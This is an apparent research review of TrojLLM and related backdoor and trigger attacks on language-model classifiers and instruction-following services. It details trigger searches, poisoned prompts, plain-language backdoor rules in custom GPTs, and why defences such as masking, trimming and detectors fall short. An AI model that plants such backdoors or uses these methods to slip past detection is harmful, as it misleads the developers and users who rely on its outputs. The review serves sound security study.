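The style experiment is useful evidence because it tests the same trigger with and without the poisoned prompt. The trigger-search results make the same comparison for classification, but the attacker's own search produced the "clean" seed prompt. For RoBERTa-large on SST-2, that seed was probably "ExecutiveReviewer", which a developer would be unlikely to write. A model may be easier to mislead when its instructions are this short and strange. If so, even the 93.7% success rate for the trigger alone is partly due to the attacker's prompt.

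The paper doesn't report testing the same triggers with ordinary hand-written prompts, for either RoBERTa-large or GPT-4. Such a test would show whether the hidden behaviour lies in the attacker's prompt or in the model itself. If "great" still flipped the classification of nine in ten negative reviews after a prompt such as "Overall, the film was", the attacker wouldn't need to supply a prompt, and every developer using a similar classifier would be exposed. If the rate fell to one in three, the attack would depend on getting the victim to adopt the attacker's prompt, and the paper's comparison between prompts and model parameters would look much stronger.

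It also needs a comparison with triggers that anybody could guess, such as "excellent" and "wonderful". If these worked about as well as the triggers from the search, the reinforcement learning would have added little on film reviews. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* includes a measurement that could help. It compares the model's internal activity for a candidate trigger with its activity for ordinary examples of the target class. A high similarity for "great" would suggest that the word works through its usual meaning. That measurement requires access to the model's internals, which is possible for RoBERTa-large, but trying "excellent" on GPT-4 would have required only more queries.

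## What came before and after it, and what defends against it?

Before TrojLLM, attackers needed a model's gradients to find a universal trigger or poison a prompt, but TrojLLM used queries instead. Within a year, researchers could attack models that follow instructions more easily by writing the hidden rule into the prompt in plain English. Defences have made less progress. The main defence tested against TrojLLM hides random words in the input, but about half the attacks still succeed on film reviews.

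### Earlier attacks

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for triggers by using gradients to estimate which replacement token would most increase the chance of a wrong answer, swapping it in, and repeating. Putting the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The search excluded sentiment words, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would make the attack too easy, and this rule would also have excluded TrojLLM's trigger "great".

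These triggers also worked on models that had not been used to find them. Wallace and colleagues used two models to find the trigger word "nobody" for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, adding the word cut a third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5%. An attacker could therefore already target a closed model by searching for a trigger on a similar open one and hoping it carried over.

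*Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks on classifiers that developers build by adding a prompt to a public model and training it on a few examples. The first, AToP, searches for strings that stop the public model from filling in missing words correctly. It found triggers such as "Videos Loading Replay", which resemble scraps of web pages left in the training data. The second, BToP, plants a backdoor by training the public model to respond to rare tokens such as "cf". The backdoor still worked after the developer's own training and succeeded on 99.9% of film reviews.

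TrojLLM does not compare searched prompts with ordinary hand-written ones, but the AToP results are also relevant to that comparison. On film reviews, AToP's triggers succeeded 36% of the time with short hand-written templates such as "It was ___", and 84% of the time when the template had no words. On news stories, the rates were 8% and 61%. A natural prompt may therefore make a classifier much harder to mislead. TrojLLM's triggers could behave differently, since they are designed to produce a particular label and its victim models have had no extra training.

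In *PPT*, Du, Zhao and colleagues hid a backdoor in a soft prompt without changing the model's parameters. With a clean soft prompt, RoBERTa-base gave the target label to 6.5% of film reviews from the other class when the trigger "cf" was added to them. With the poisoned prompt, it did so for 100%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by only one point, to 92.1%.

TrojLLM's prompt-only search was an attempt at the same thing with discrete tokens, but it produced a classifier no better than guessing. One likely reason is that Du and colleagues could adjust 15,360 numbers in their soft prompt (20 vectors of 768 numbers each), while TrojLLM could select only a few tokens.

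In *Bad Prompt*, by Cai, Xu and colleagues, the attacker is a company that trains a classifier for a customer and can change both the classifier's soft prompt and its parameters. Like TrojLLM, the attack, usually written BadPrompt, needs only 16 training examples per class and starts from words that favour the attacker's answer. It takes candidate triggers from texts that already have the target label, keeps the ones that most strongly predict that label, and picks the best one for each input.

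*PromptAttack* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) used gradients to find discrete prompts that lower a classifier's accuracy across all inputs. On SST-2, RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 33.0%. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because there is no trigger and a developer would notice the damage in the first test.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the victim has to adopt | Where the behaviour lies |
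|---|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial triggers | Gradients of the victim model or a similar one | Nothing from the attacker | Existing weaknesses of the model |
| AToP | Gradients of the public base model | Nothing from the attacker | Existing weaknesses of the base model |
| BToP | The ability to train the base model | The altered base model | The model's parameters |
| PPT | Gradients of the base model | A soft prompt | The soft prompt |
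| BadPrompt | Control of training | The trained classifier | The soft prompt and the parameters |
| PromptAttack | Gradients of the victim model | A discrete prompt | The prompt, with no trigger |
| TrojLLM | Queries to the victim model | Nothing, or a discrete prompt | Mostly existing weaknesses on film reviews, with more in the prompt on some other tasks |

### Is TrojLLM better, and was it first?

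An appendix to TrojLLM compares its SST-2 results with those of earlier attacks. The fairest comparison is with PPT, which reached 100% attack success using a soft prompt and 60,613 training examples. TrojLLM reached 96.65% using a discrete prompt, 32 examples and no gradients.

Other figures in the comparison are unreliable. Xue and colleagues list PPT's result under RoBERTa-large, but Du and colleagues used the smaller RoBERTa-base. The row for BToP gives an attack success rate of 33.4%, which is AToP's rate; BToP's was 99.9%. The row for universal adversarial triggers gives 48.5% for a three-token trigger, but that number appears to come from a one-word trigger tested on a different model. The three-word trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" made its victim model misclassify 70.9% of positive reviews. The last two errors make TrojLLM's lead look larger than it was.

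The papers also count success differently. Xu and colleagues consider only reviews that the model first classified correctly, and count a success if any one of several triggers changes the answer. Du and colleagues count reviews from outside the target class. These differences could easily outweigh the gap of three or four points between TrojLLM and PPT.

Xue and colleagues call their work "the first Trojan attack on black-box LLMs-based APIs". The claim is fair in a narrow sense, because none of these earlier attacks used queries alone to find both a trigger and a poisoned discrete prompt. It is weaker for the trigger alone, because Wallace and colleagues had already misled models without using those models' gradients. Calling the attack a "Trojan" also has little support on commercial services, because Xue and colleagues do not report how well the triggers worked on GPT-3 or GPT-4 without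 the poisoned prompts.

### Writing the rule in plain language

In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied services such as OpenAI's GPTs, which let people make and share a custom version of ChatGPT by writing instructions for it. The attacker adds a rule to those instructions, for example that any sentence containing "cf" should be labeled positive. The model follows this rule as it would any other, so the attacker doesn't need gradients, training or a search for tokens.

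Zhang and colleagues tested six models on five classification tasks. On SST-2, with "positive" as the target label, GPT-4 gave that label to every review containing "cf", and its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 96.0%, the same as without the rule. On a spam-detection task, the attack succeeded every time on all six models. It was less reliable with more classes and longer texts, and it succeeded only 29% of the time for one combination of model and target label on Amazon product reviews. The more capable models were generally easier to attack, probably because they follow instructions better.

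Here the trigger is arbitrary and the prompt produces the behaviour, which TrojLLM never achieved with "cf". Discrete prompts can therefore carry a real backdoor if they are long enough to state a rule and the model can follow it. The rule can also depend on grammar or meaning. In one version, the attacker instructed the model to label all world news as positive, and so did not have to insert anything into the text.

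The GPT-4 results suggest that TrojLLM's short prompts reduce accuracy on capable models. GPT-4 classified 96.0% of clean SST-2 reviews correctly with an ordinary instruction and four examples, but 87.9% with TrojLLM's poisoned prompt. The two papers used different samples of reviews and perhaps different versions of GPT-4, but a gap of eight points is large. Poisoning may account for only a small part of it, since in the label-only tests on GPT-3, Xue and colleagues' poisoned prompt scored 83.1%, compared with 85.2% for a clean prompt of the same length found by search.

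Anyone who sees the instructions can spot a plain-language rule, but custom GPTs normally hide their instructions from users, so the platform has to check them. When Zhang and colleagues planted a rule in 198 real GPT prompts and had GPT-4 check them sentence by sentence, it caught every one but also flagged 7.7% of clean prompts. GPT-3.5 also caught every one and flagged 5.8% of clean prompts, a rate that would still wrongly flag about 174,000 of three million GPTs. This check would probably miss TrojLLM's prompts, because "ReportGroupRate" doesn't state a rule, though a reviewer might find it odd.

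Zhang and colleagues describe earlier backdoor research as focused on training and do not cite TrojLLM, but a later survey groups the two attacks together. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by whether they happen during pre-training, fine-tuning or use. They place both attacks in the last group, as black-box attacks, and label TrojLLM's trigger "token-level".

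This classification describes the attacker's access well, but it doesn't separate planted behaviour from existing weaknesses. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "natural" trojans for weaknesses that a model develops on its own by learning misleading shortcuts from its training data. An attacker can exploit them much like planted ones. The term suits a trigger such as "great".

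There appears to be no published test of TrojLLM on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The results for instruction backdoors suggest that better models will be more vulnerable to rules written in plain language, but they don't show whether a single trigger word can still reverse a current model's rating of a film review.

### Removing tokens from the prompt

Xue and colleagues propose detecting a poisoned prompt by deleting tokens and watching accuracy on ordinary inputs. They expect a clean prompt to become much less accurate, because it needs all its tokens, and a poisoned prompt to change little, because the attacker added tokens to a seed that already worked. A defender who suspects a prompt can keep trimming it until accuracy drops sharply. The paper reports no test of this idea.

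TrojLLM's main results give the test some support. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset, going from the poisoned prompt back to the seed would lower clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. But there are no figures for how much a typical clean prompt loses, and many clean prompts surely contain spare words. Deleting "Overall" from "Overall, the film was" may change nothing, in which case the test would flag a clean prompt. The defender also needs many labelled examples. With 32, one changed answer moves accuracy by about three points, which is more than the difference the defender is trying to measure.

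Even perfect trimming would do little against the attack on film reviews, because it would only restore the seed, and the trigger already worked well with the seed. Trimming would help more against short triggers on news stories, and it might remove the attack entirely in the style-transfer experiment.

Xue and colleagues also suggest fine-pruning, which removes parts of a network that stay inactive on clean inputs, and distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Zhou and colleagues list these as TrojLLM's "known defenses", but the TrojLLM paper reports no test of either. Both change a model's parameters, which an API customer cannot do, and TrojLLM plants nothing in the parameters that they could remove.

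### Hiding words in the input

Three of TrojLLM's authors helped write *CR-UTP* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2024), the main defence tested against it. *CR-UTP* makes many copies of each input, hides a different random selection of words in each, classifies them all, and takes the majority answer. The aim is to hide the trigger in enough copies for the correct label to win the vote.

Suppose each word has a probability *p* of being hidden and the trigger has *r* tokens. The chance of hiding the whole trigger is about *p*^*r*. In the worst case, any visible part of the trigger is enough to produce the target label, so the attacker wins every copy in which some of it remains. The correct answer can then win a majority only if more than half the copies hide all of it:

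*p*^*r* > 0.5

The defender must therefore hide more than 50% of words for a one-token trigger, 71% for two tokens and 79% for three. Hiding that many is necessary but not sufficient, because the model must also classify the text correctly from the words that remain. With 70% of words hidden and a one-token trigger, about 70% of copies are free of the trigger, and the model must get at least 71% of those right to reach a majority. An average SST-2 review has 19 words, so the model would see only about six of them in each copy.

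Lou and colleagues deal with the lost information by searching for prompts that work well on masked text, using the same type of reinforcement-learning search as TrojLLM. They then combine the votes of five such prompts. The results below, in per cent, are for RoBERTa-large with 70% of words masked.

| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
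| SST-2 | None | 92.7 | 91.9 | 53.8 |
| SST-2 | CR-UTP | 85.7 | 50.6 | 73.0 |
| Yelp | None | 95.4 | 87.9 | 51.4 |
| Yelp | CR-UTP | 85.6 | 20.1 | 82.9 |
| AG's News | None | 88.9 | 94.5 | 78.6 |
| AG's News | CR-UTP | 84.3 | 18.8 | 78.7 |

The defence works much better on Yelp's longer reviews, where many useful words remain after masking. On SST-2 it lowers clean accuracy by seven points and still leaves an attack success rate of 50.6%. A useless trigger would score 50% if the rate covered every review, but the Yelp figures imply that it covers only reviews from outside the target class, assuming balanced classes. A classifier with 82.9% accuracy on triggered Yelp reviews must give the target label to at least about a third of them, yet the reported attack success rate is 20.1%. If Lou and colleagues counted SST-2 in the same way, half the reviews that the attacker wanted to flip still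 flipped.

Without the defence, the attack success of 94.5% and accuracy of 78.6% reported for AG's News cannot both be right. If the dataset's four classes are balanced, only a quarter of stories belong to the target class, so a trigger that sends 94.5% of stories to that class would leave accuracy at about 30% at most. The apparent fall in attack success from 94.5% to 18.8% is therefore poor evidence for the defence. Clean accuracy on SST-2 with random masking alone is also inconsistent, at 80.9% in one table and 70.5% in another.

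Lou and colleagues also tested CR-UTP on Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 and reported attack success more than 30 points lower than with random masking alone. They describe TrojLLM only as a search for a universal trigger, so these experiments probably did not include TrojLLM's poisoned prompts. A developer who adopts CR-UTP would use CR-UTP's own prompts anyway. The extra computation could also be a problem, because CR-UTP classifies every input many times with each of five prompts.

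Filtering out words that don't fit the sentence takes less computation. Xu and colleagues removed any word whose deletion made the text more predictable to GPT-2. On film reviews, this reduced the success of AToP's three-token triggers from 33.4% to 18.8% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. BToP still succeeded 79.7% of the time. TrojLLM's everyday words may be harder to filter than "cf", and a filter that deletes words like "great" will also damage reviews that contain no trigger.

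### Detectors for planted backdoors

Newer detectors mostly look for tampering in the model. *ConfGuard*, a 2025 detector, needs only the model's output and token probabilities. It looks for a run of tokens that the model generates with unusually high confidence. But it is designed for backdoors planted in training, and a classifier that answers with one word doesn't produce a run of tokens to examine.

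Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches from the TrojAI programme. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, so it cannot detect an attack that changes only the prompt. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to a string that causes it, and was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions. But finding a word such as "great" would not prove that anyone had attacked the system. To catch a poisoned prompt, a defender would have to run the search once with that prompt and once with a trusted one, then compare the results. The programme concentrated on inspecting trained models, and Reese and colleagues conclude that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection computationally infeasible for today's largest language models.
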